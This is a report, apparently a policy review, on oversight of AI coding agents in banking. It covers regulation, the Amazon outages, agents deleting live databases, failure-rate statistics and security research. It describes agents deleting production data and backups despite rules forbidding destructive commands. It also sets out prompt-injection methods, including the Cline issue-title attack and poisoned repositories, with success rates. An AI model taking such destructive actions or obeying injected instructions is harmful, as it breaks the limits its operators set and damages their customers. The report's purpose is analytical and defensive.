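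A large bank can negotiate its contract with a supplier. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests a separate AI addendum that allocates liability, gives the bank audit rights and requires the supplier to report incidents and major changes. An addendum matters for existing contracts too, because a supplier may add an agent to a product the bank already uses without changing the terms. A duty to cooperate with investigations could be as valuable to the bank as financial compensation, since some of the evidence about a model's behaviour may exist only in the supplier's systems.

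### American rules that mention agents

From 2011, the main US guidance on managing the risks of models in banks was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it on 17 April 2026. Kang's paper still refers to SR 11-7, so a bank that adopts his scheme should update that part.

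The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and changing too quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their own risk management. A coding agent is therefore outside the guidance, but a statistical model that estimates credit losses is still covered even if a coding agent helped to write it, because the guidance defines a model by what it does.

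The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC addressed the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is named after the US government's new term for artificial intelligence and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It lists uses including payments, credit decisions and operations, but not software development. The list isn't exhaustive, so an examiner could apply the framework to a coding agent.

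The main principle of the OCC's framework is that controls could increase with the consequences of a failure. The OCC explains that a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that can write only to its own branch is less risky than one that can release code, even if both use the same model. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists other factors that examiners may consider, such as whether the bank can reverse an action and trace how the system reached a result. The framework has four illustrative risk tiers but assigns no fixed controls to them.

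According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework includes keeping enough records to reconstruct significant actions by an AI system. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that, for higher-risk uses, examiners may consider whether the people overseeing the system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An engineer with 30 pull requests waiting has the authority to reject one, but her practical ability to do so depends on how much time the bank gives her to review them.

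None of this creates a new duty. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the OCC's framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator and notes that its language is largely permissive, describing what banks "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC prepared the text with AI assistance and says a human reviewed, edited and approved it. This statement is probably enough for a guidance document, but it doesn't name the approver or give reasons, so a bank shouldn't use it as a template for approving changes to a ledger.

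Examiners' questions can influence a bank even without a binding rule. In October 2026, Khaleej Times carried a Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*. Two unnamed people said the three US regulators were asking how banks monitor and approve agents' actions and whether they can track and audit agents' decisions. The regulators declined to comment.

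The FDIC is also considering changes to its technology examinations. In a request for information, it asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three regulators to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers. If the changes stay in place, an examiner who finds poor approval records may have less power to make the bank improve them.

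### AI policies in Singapore and Thailand

The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The proposal covers AI agents as well as older kinds of AI. Financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. A coding agent that merges its own work would presumably score higher on reliance than one whose work a person always checks. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it can consider how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk.

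The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when a financial firm uses AI for strategic functions, such as approving credit or transfers. According to Kang, it also requires controls throughout an AI system's life, including on data quality, explainability and cyber-security. He argues that if a person must oversee AI that approves loans, a person should also oversee a coding agent that writes the code for approving them.

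That is a sensible way to run a bank, but it is Kang's interpretation. An agent that edits a fixed lending rule doesn't approve loans itself, and the running code may contain no AI. A Thai bank would want to ask its supervisor before treating Kang's reading as the legal minimum or relying on the narrower one.

### General rules that cover agents' code

The rules that most clearly require independent approval of code don't mention AI agents. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their systems in a controlled way. Regulation 2024/1774 sets out the details, including the separation of duties. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it uses an outside technology supplier, including the maker of an AI agent.

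Firms that handle payment-card data agree by contract to follow the card industry's standard, PCI DSS. If a firm relies on manual code review for its own software, the reviewer must not be the code's author and must know how to review code for security, and management must approve the change before release. The standard allows automated review as an alternative.

These rules lead to different answers for the engineer who approved her own agent's date filter:

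| Rule | Relevant requirement | Is her approval enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2024/1774 | Whoever approves a change must be independent of whoever requests or implements it | No, because she requested it |
| PCI DSS, where the firm uses manual review | Someone other than the author reviews the code, and management approves it | Arguably for the review, since the agent wrote the code, but management must still approve |
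| SOC 2 | The firm authorises, tests and approves changes in a controlled way | It depends on the controls the firm has adopted |

Whether PCI DSS lets the engineer who directed an agent review its code depends on which of them counts as the author. The standard is worded for code with a human author, so either reading is possible. A bank that wants one rule for all its code would be safest with the EU's, because it excludes the requester whoever counts as the author.

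American banks must also follow general information-security standards. These require a bank to consider measures such as segregation of duties for employees with access to customer information, and to adopt those that suit it. The standards leave much more to the bank's judgement than the EU regulation does.

British rules put more weight on individual managers. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, large banks name a senior manager responsible for technology and internal operations. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can take action against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. If agents had been approving changes through engineers' accounts for a year, the regulator could reasonably ask what the manager had done to find out, though it wouldn't expect the manager to have read the date filter.

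### Why the EU AI Act seldom covers a coding tool

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, and to stop them if necessary. The Act classes systems as high-risk mostly according to their purpose. The listed purposes include assessing whether a person is creditworthy, which is the main example in banking, but not writing software.

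An AI system that scores loan applicants is high-risk and needs human oversight when it is used. A coding agent that helps to build the system doesn't become high-risk merely because it wrote some of the code. The bank would still need evidence of how the scoring system was designed and tested, and the agent's records could help provide it.

A coding platform could fall under the Act if it is used to manage staff. The high-risk list includes systems intended to evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. If a bank used an AI system to rate engineers from their coding sessions and assign their work, Article 14 on human oversight could apply to that system. It would protect the engineers from unsupervised decisions about their jobs, but the code they approved would still come under the ordinary rules on software changes.

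## Outages and deletions in which agents took part

Responsibility is harder to assign after an outage than in a policy, because the people involved may disagree about what went wrong. Amazon has disputed press reports that its AI tools contributed to outages in December 2025 and March 2026. In the spring of 2026, two smaller operators said coding agents had deleted their live databases.

The evidence on Amazon comes from unnamed employees, leaked documents and the company's replies. The accounts of the deletions come mostly from the people who lost the data, and neither set of evidence includes an independent investigation.

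### Amazon's outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a tool that tracks customers' spending on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that, according to four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system. According to GeekWire, which sets out both sides, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the running software and settings behind the service.

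In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program uses when working on a system.

| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it deleted an environment | A misconfigured role led to an interruption. The rebuttal doesn't say whether Kiro deleted anything |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
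| Extent | A system that customers use to explore their costs | That one service, in one of 39 regions, with no inquiries from customers |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervening | User error, which could have happened with any tool or by hand |

The two accounts are compatible on most of these points. Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reports that the agent had its operator's permissions and that no second person had to approve the change. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

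How much of the blame belongs to the agent is still disputed. On the sources' account, the outage required both a role that allowed the environment to be deleted and an agent that tried to delete it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer who knew the service might well have realised that customers would lose it for hours and looked for a smaller repair.

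An Amazon spokesperson called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". It would support this claim if engineers attempted destructive changes as often as agents with similar permissions do, but Amazon's rebuttal includes no figures on this.

The sources also described an earlier outage, which three employees said involved Amazon Q Developer, a chatbot that helps engineers write code. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore seems to dispute only where in its business the incident happened.

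Both sides have reasons to favour their own version: Amazon sells Kiro to its customers, and some AWS employees were already concerned about automation without human oversight. The company wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Jacobs. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". "Small" seems fair for an outage of a cost-reporting tool in one region, but the same combination of a broad role and a drastic repair could do much more damage in a bank's payments system.

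### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in a single week in early March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that one lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. The company's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. Attendance is normally optional but was mandatory this time, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. Amazon describes the meeting as a routine review.

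A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many customers or systems. It cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in the trend, which went back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The deletion doesn't show whether the reference was wrong.

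Amazon said in a second public statement that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have.

Again, the accounts conflict less than they appear to. Amazon's statement covers a few outages within one week, while the note described a trend over several months. When an engineer changes a setting on an agent's advice, that is also an AI-assisted change, even though the agent wrote no code. The statement therefore does not show how many of the earlier incidents involved AI tools.

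Amazon goes further and says the cause of the one incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because the tool gave wrong advice and the engineer acted on it. The outdated page and the weak limits on the damage also contributed, and Amazon could reasonably consider them more important. The case also shows that an agent can contribute to an outage without access to production. A colleague who reviews the engineer's change may be unable to tell that it relies on an outdated page.

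Business Insider obtained internal figures for two of the outages. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* relays them:

| Date | Reported damage | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors | Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant, was a main contributor |
| 5 March | 6.3 million lost orders, with US orders down 99 per cent | Someone deployed a production change without approval |

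On these figures, the second outage lost more than 50 times as many orders as the first. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved an AI tool, the worse outage did not involve one, and a missing approval was one of its main causes. The Indian Express dates the six-hour outage to 2 March, while Roytburg dates it to 5 March.

Staff cuts may also have played a part. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January 2026, and several engineers told the Financial Times that they had more urgent incidents to deal with as a result. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more disruption. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another unnamed engineer as saying that people had come to rely on AI so heavily that they "stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's impression of a very large company.

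### Which approval rules Amazon changed

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. It cited an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that there is no such requirement. In its public statement, Amazon denied more broadly that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

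Yet three weeks earlier, Amazon had announced mandatory peer review for production access. The two statements can both be true, because the peer review was a response to the December outage at AWS and applies whether or not an engineer uses AI. Reports of a third set of rules make the picture more complicated:

| Reported rule | Where it applies | Source | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
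| A colleague reviews production access | AWS | Amazon | Confirmed |
| A senior engineer signs off AI-assisted changes by less senior engineers | Retail site | An internal email seen by the Financial Times | Denied |
| Two people review each code change, and engineers document changes more fully | Retail site | Internal documents seen by Business Insider | The statement denies new approval rules only for engineers working with AI tools |

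NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for critical systems, and the two-reviewer rule appears to be part of it. Treadwell told staff that the reset would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop while the company invested in more durable safeguards, some of them automated. Amazon also reportedly told the owners of 335 systems that can directly affect customers to audit how their teams change production code.

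If the rule covers every engineer, Amazon can adopt it and still truthfully deny having new approval rules for AI-assisted work. It is unclear whether managers proposed the senior sign-off and then dropped it, or whether the email described something less formal.

A general rule is easier to apply than one for AI-assisted changes only, because nobody has to decide what counts as AI-assisted. At a company where most developers use AI every week, that label could cover almost every change. An engineer could also avoid the extra approval by leaving the AI tool out of her description of the change.

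"Peer review for production access" could also mean two things: a colleague approves each change that an engineer or agent makes to the live system, or a colleague approves only the engineer's access to it. Under the second reading, a colleague could approve access and never see a later command that deletes the environment. Amazon's internal report on the December outage might explain how the safeguard works, but the company never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

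### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and recent backups in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations, payments and customer records.

Most of what is known comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent was doing a routine task when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume (roughly the equivalent of a disk) at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent treated the volume as part of the staging system, a test version of the service, but the volume held the live data.

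The agent could do this because it had access tokens with broad permissions for both the test system and the live one. Railway's interface then carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the data, so the agent deleted them too.

Written instructions didn't prevent the deletion either. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes Crane as saying that both Cursor's built-in rules and his own project's rules failed. One rule prohibited the agent from running destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked for them.

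PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup. Crane and his customers began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile, some rental firms couldn't find the records of people who had arrived to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, which it wrote when Crane asked it to explain what it had done. The list is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake even when the explanation is wrong. How much access the tokens gave and where the backups were stored are better evidence, and both can be checked. Crane also said he had contacted lawyers, which gave him a reason to emphasise other companies' failings.

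In the other case, the engineer, Alexey Grigorev, blamed himself. He was using Claude Code to update a new website when the agent began to destroy the live version of a site that held years of course data. Nolan attributes this to a small setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev wanted the duplicates removed, but the agent removed the live system, including its database.

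The agent had permission to destroy live systems because Grigorev had let it both prepare and carry out the changes. He later wrote that this removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. If he had asked the agent to list what it would delete, for example, he might have recognised the live database. He recovered the data with help from AWS support.

Antipov (2026) reports a similar case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on a Russian security news site. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups restored only part of the data. The developer had reportedly given the agent unrestricted rights.

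In all three cases, the agent deleted live data that it had treated as test data or a duplicate. Narrow permissions are the best protection against this, but a firm should also plan how to recover when they fail. It could store backups with a separate provider, or at least under credentials that neither the agent nor the engineer who runs it can use. The cloud provider could also keep deleted data for a few days before erasing it permanently, though this adds storage costs and may make it harder to meet customers' requests to erase their data.

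Even a good backup may lack the most recent data. If a bank copies its ledger every midnight and an agent deletes the ledger at 4 pm, the copy is missing 16 hours of payments. The bank therefore also needs a separate record of each payment made since the copy, and should regularly practise rebuilding the ledger from the two.

A large bank is unlikely to repeat the PocketOS case exactly, because it would normally keep its backups separate from its live data and put different people in charge of each. Amazon is a closer comparison because it has thousands of engineers and long experience running critical systems. Its December outage suggests that a large firm can still give an agent permissions that are too broad.

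### Change failure rate

Amazon's briefing note described a rising number of incidents, but a firm can't tell from a count of incidents whether its changes have become less reliable. It needs its change failure rate, which is the number of failed changes divided by the total number of changes.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 changes a month and 2 per cent of them fail, which gives 20 failures. If agents raise the number of changes to 3,100 and the failure rate stays the same, the bank will have 62 failures. Pull requests grew by the same factor, 3.1, at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

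An increase in failures harms the bank's customers even if the failure rate stays constant. If the rate has risen, the bank should find out what is wrong with the new changes. If only the number of changes has risen, it might do better to release fewer of them, or to detect and reverse the bad ones faster.

Monthly figures also vary by chance. With a true failure rate of 2 per cent, there would usually be between 11 and 29 failures in 1,000 changes, and between 47 and 77 in 3,100. Failures could therefore rise from 15 to 70 without any change in the underlying rate. The bank would need several months of data to be confident about whether the rate had changed.

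A stable rate can also hide a real decline if agents mainly add easy changes. In this invented example, both types of change become less reliable, but the overall rate goes down slightly:

| Type of change | Before agents | Failures | With agents | Failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minor | 900 | 9 (1%) | 3,000 | 45 (1.5%) |
| Major | 100 | 11 (11%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 3,100 | 60 (1.9%) |

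A bank should therefore calculate the rate separately for each type of change, and for changes made with and without agents. Only similar changes can be compared fairly, because engineers may keep the hardest work for themselves.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. A bank might count every change that causes an incident, or only those it has to undo. A low revert rate can hide many faults that engineers fix without undoing the change. If a team splits each change into three and the same number of faults reach customers, its failure rate falls by two-thirds even though its work is no better.

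Some of the worst incidents wouldn't appear in a company's change failure rate. The PocketOS agent deleted the database directly, without submitting a code change, so the deletion might not have counted as a failed change. A bank should record damaging actions by agents separately.

Surveys of code quality don't fill this gap. Nolan cites a study in which CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. These issues don't necessarily lead to failures, because a reviewer may catch them or they may never affect a user. David Loker, CodeRabbit's vice-president of AI, says that the increase in output is easy to measure but its later effects are hard to trace.

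Amazon hasn't published the figures needed to settle whether AI tools caused its outages: how many changes its engineers made with and without the tools, and how many of each failed. If the tools had no effect on failure rates and were used in 80 per cent of changes, they would still be involved in about 80 per cent of failures. A list of incidents involving AI therefore isn't enough to show that AI caused them, and Amazon can't show that AI's involvement was a coincidence without those figures.

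### What public records miss

None of these cases happened at a bank. Unnamed sources told Reuters that no bank had suffered an incident like Hugging Face's. That does not rule out smaller failures, such as an agent miscalculating interest or deleting a test database without escaping its sandbox or attacking anyone.

The low number of public cases is weak evidence that banks have had few such failures. Crane could describe his company's loss on social media the next day because he owned the company. A bank engineer who did the same would probably lose her job. EU banks have to report major technology incidents to their supervisors under DORA, but the public doesn't normally see those reports, and banks may never disclose smaller incidents.

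Amazon's December outage became public about two months later because employees spoke to a newspaper. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, followed with its entry, *Incident 1442* (2026), on 5 April, almost four months after the outage. The entry gives 15 December as an approximate date because the press reported only that the outage happened in the middle of the month.

Entries that rely on press reports can also introduce errors. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says Kiro made unauthorised changes that led to at least two outages. The Financial Times' sources had said that engineers allowed Kiro to make the changes, and that the earlier outage involved a different tool. *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, a Reuters report carried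 by The Standard, puts both outages in December, although employees described one as earlier. Anyone who counts incidents from these sources could easily get the number or the dates wrong.

Firms' own records may also omit an agent's role in an incident. Amazon classed the December outage as user error with misconfigured access controls. If a bank's incident system has one field for the cause and an engineer enters "access controls" for a similar outage, the entry is accurate, but a later search for AI incidents won't find it.

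Public records also over-represent dramatic failures. People quickly notice when a database disappears, but customers may take months to notice that a date filter uses the wrong date, and the bank may never find out that an agent wrote the code. Near misses are even less visible because outage records don't include them. Loker described AI-written code that looked valid but would have brought down his company's live database if it had been released.

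A bank could easily improve its records by adding a few questions to its incident form: whether an agent wrote the change, carried out the action or gave the advice, which session was involved, and who approved the result. Supervisors could add the same questions to the incident reports that banks already send them. They could then compare failures across banks without requiring any bank to publish its own.

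## Security weaknesses agents bring into software development

Nobody attacked the companies in those outages and deletions. But coding agents also create openings for attackers, and the code they write can contain weaknesses that someone exploits months later. There are four separate risks, although one can lead to another:

| Risk | Cause | Possible harm at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | The agent leaves out a check that nobody asked for | One customer can see another's payments |
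| Prompt injection | The agent takes outside text for an instruction | The agent carries out a stranger's commands with its own permissions |
| Compromised tools | An attacker alters an extension or package before the bank installs it | Malicious code runs on engineers' computers |
| Data leakage | The agent passes on something it has read | Credentials or customers' details leave the bank |

Researchers have measured insecure code and prompt injection in tests and in open-source projects. The confirmed attacks hit makers of coding tools, not banks.

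### Insecure code

An engineer who asks an agent to filter payments by date probably won't mention that customers must see only their own payments. If the agent leaves out that check, the filter still passes any test that uses a single account.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. In each task, an agent had to write a missing function, a whole file or a larger part of a project from a description that did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

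In a test of six agents running 2026 models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 per cent of tasks. Even the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in only 25.1 per cent. In one task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a file-import feature, wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked. It failed all four security tests because it used an unsafe method to read uploaded files. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe method from the same library.

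The researchers chose places where a project had already had a security fault, and they favoured complicated ones, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. The original faulty code would have failed the security tests in every task, and no human programmers took the test for comparison.

Agents produced working, secure code most often on memory-safety tasks, where the missing check usually belongs right beside the code they are writing. They succeeded in 34.3 per cent of those attempts, 18.3 per cent of attempts at access control, and 0.7 per cent of attempts at tasks where the program had to avoid disclosing information. Rules about who may see what are often missing from both the request and the code, so the agent has to work them out from how people will use the program.

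### Comparisons with human code

Two studies comparing agents or models with people reach different results. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched 8,933 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for eight kinds of suspicious pattern. At least one appeared in 2.9 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 per cent of the human ones. Credentials written directly into the code appeared in 0.9 per cent of the agents' and 2.2 per cent of the human ones. Claude Code's overall rate was 9.5 per cent, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as other agents'.

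Searching code for suspicious patterns can flag code that has no real weakness, and it may miss problems such as a missing access check, which may leave no pattern to find. People may also have given the agents easier work.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, controlled for the task. They took 787,562 functions from open-source projects and had AI models write each one again from its description. A scanner then looked for security weaknesses in all the versions:

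| Functions with a security finding | Human | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The models did worse than people in Python and Java. In C, however, the human code had 13,565 severe findings, compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Length may explain part of this difference, because the human C functions had more than twice as many lines on average.

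These models are older than the agents Wu, Ge and colleagues tested, and they worked without an agent's tools. Improta and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and got security findings on about a third of them, but they had chosen tasks that were prone to errors.

Many everyday changes by agents may not affect security. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no discussion, and found that 98.5 per cent caused no net change in a project's number of vulnerabilities. The other 1.5 per cent could still matter to a bank that merges thousands of changes a month. The study also found that a pull request's effect on security made no difference to whether the project accepted it, so reviewers apparently weren't filtering out the harmful ones.

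### Whether newer models are safer

Newer models are much better at writing code that works, but the evidence that their code is more secure is weak. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68 per cent of the security tests, and six of the 11 passed between 50 and 53 per cent. Across more than 100 models over four years, the average pass rate stayed at 56 per cent. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits from reporting that generated code is insecure. The average can also stay flat while the best models improve, if weaker new models keep joining the sample.

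According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), models built for coding were no more secure than general-purpose ones, so a bank can't assume that a specialised model would solve the problem.

Agent benchmarks also show little sign of rapid progress. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable weaknesses in more than 70 per cent of the agent-written code that worked. In the test by Wu, Ge and colleagues, the equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 72 per cent. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison can't rule out an improvement.

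### Old weaknesses in new code

Agents are supposed to follow the conventions of the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also copy that code's security weaknesses.

In one study, researchers removed code from 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a known memory fault had occurred, then asked five agents to rewrite it. Each agent did the task in two versions of the project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. On average, the agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of writing secure code fell from 91 to 42 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the test, showed the same weakness.

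The effect was much smaller when the surrounding code was unrelated to the task. In 96 tasks to build a new web service, insecure neighbouring services reduced the share of secure, working programs by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no neighbours, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points.

This is a particular problem for a bank with decades-old code. If its payments software has always written full account numbers to the logs, an agent may copy that practice into the next feature. Telling the agent to match the existing style can increase the risk. When Sun and colleagues added such an instruction to the web-service tasks, the harm from insecure neighbouring code doubled for GLM 5.3, from 4.5 to 9 points. Goldman's effort to teach agents its own conventions could therefore improve security or spread old mistakes, depending on which code the agents imitate.

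The agents often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. When the researchers asked them to check their own insecure code, the agents identified the weakness in 69.9 per cent of cases. A separate security check after the agent finishes might therefore catch many of these faults. However, the researchers asked only about code they knew to be insecure, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would wrongly flag secure code.

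### Prompt injection

A language model receives the engineer's request, the code and any web page the agent has opened as one body of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains that current models don't enforce a security boundary between instructions and other content. SQL injection, the older attack, tricks a database into treating data as a command. Programmers can largely prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has no equivalent separation.

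Known prompt-injection attacks fail against most models released recently. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attempts from GitHub and replayed them offline against five models. Four never carried out an injected instruction, but the fifth, a small, fast model, did so in about one case in five. Such models are a natural choice for sorting every new issue (a fault report or request), and issues are where strangers can most easily put text in front of an agent.

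Attacks designed by researchers can work much better. *Beyond the Payload* measured what happened when agents worked in repositories with poisoned files. These are the results for a standard request to run the tests:

| Harness and model | Attack succeeded | Agent alerted the user |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 2.9% |
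| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

The same model was more than four times as vulnerable in Codex as in OpenCode, according to *Beyond the Payload* (2026). A bank should therefore test the whole product it plans to use, with its own settings, instead of relying on the model's reputation.

### The Cline case

In December 2025, the company behind the coding agent Cline set up a Claude-based AI system to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the system could run shell commands. Rizwan (2026) says in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that an attacker could put instructions in an issue's title and get the system to run their code.

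The system had only read access to the repository, but it shared temporary storage with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, warns in *Clinejection* that the nightly credentials gave the same access as those for ordinary releases.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, but the company didn't act until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the system within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for one of them, so the exposed token kept working. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The company replaced that version after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised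 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, citing another security blog.

Rizwan traces the stolen token to the issue-sorting system, but he describes what an attacker could have done there and doesn't document what this attacker did. He says OpenClaw is legitimate software and posed no security risk, while the blog cited by LWN stresses that OpenClaw had full access to the computers where it ran. Either way, developers had not chosen to install the agent on their machines.

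Several things limited the damage. The issue-sorting system couldn't change Cline's source code, the company had already replaced the tokens for its main editor extension, and another extension used separate credentials. The company was also lucky that the attacker didn't publish something much worse.

### Compromised tools and packages

People who downloaded the unauthorised version of Cline got a compromised package just by installing or updating a tool they already trusted. This didn't require an agent to read anything suspicious.

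Amazon had a similar incident in July 2025 with the Amazon Q extension, which adds its coding assistant to a code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a token in the extension's build system had overly broad permissions. An attacker used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

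TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports that the attacker's code was meant to wipe data and that the extension had nearly a million installs. The code included a prompt, a plain-language instruction to an AI system, which a scanner that looks for known malicious programs may be less likely to recognise. An extension can usually reach whatever the developer's account can, so the possible damage depended on each user's files and cloud permissions.

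AWS said the code failed to run because of a syntax error, so it changed no services or customer environments. The attacker's mistake protected people who had already installed the extension. AWS protected later users by revoking the token, withdrawing the version and releasing a clean one.

A bank can reduce this risk by waiting before it installs new versions. Even a one-day delay would have avoided the unauthorised Cline release. But the delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so the bank needs a way to approve those sooner.

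Tools can also have unintentional weaknesses. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in software behind Amazon Q's editor extensions. If a developer opened and trusted a malicious project, commands in its configuration files could run automatically. In an earlier notice, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged prompt-injection problems that could let some commands run without human confirmation.

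### Secrets and customer data

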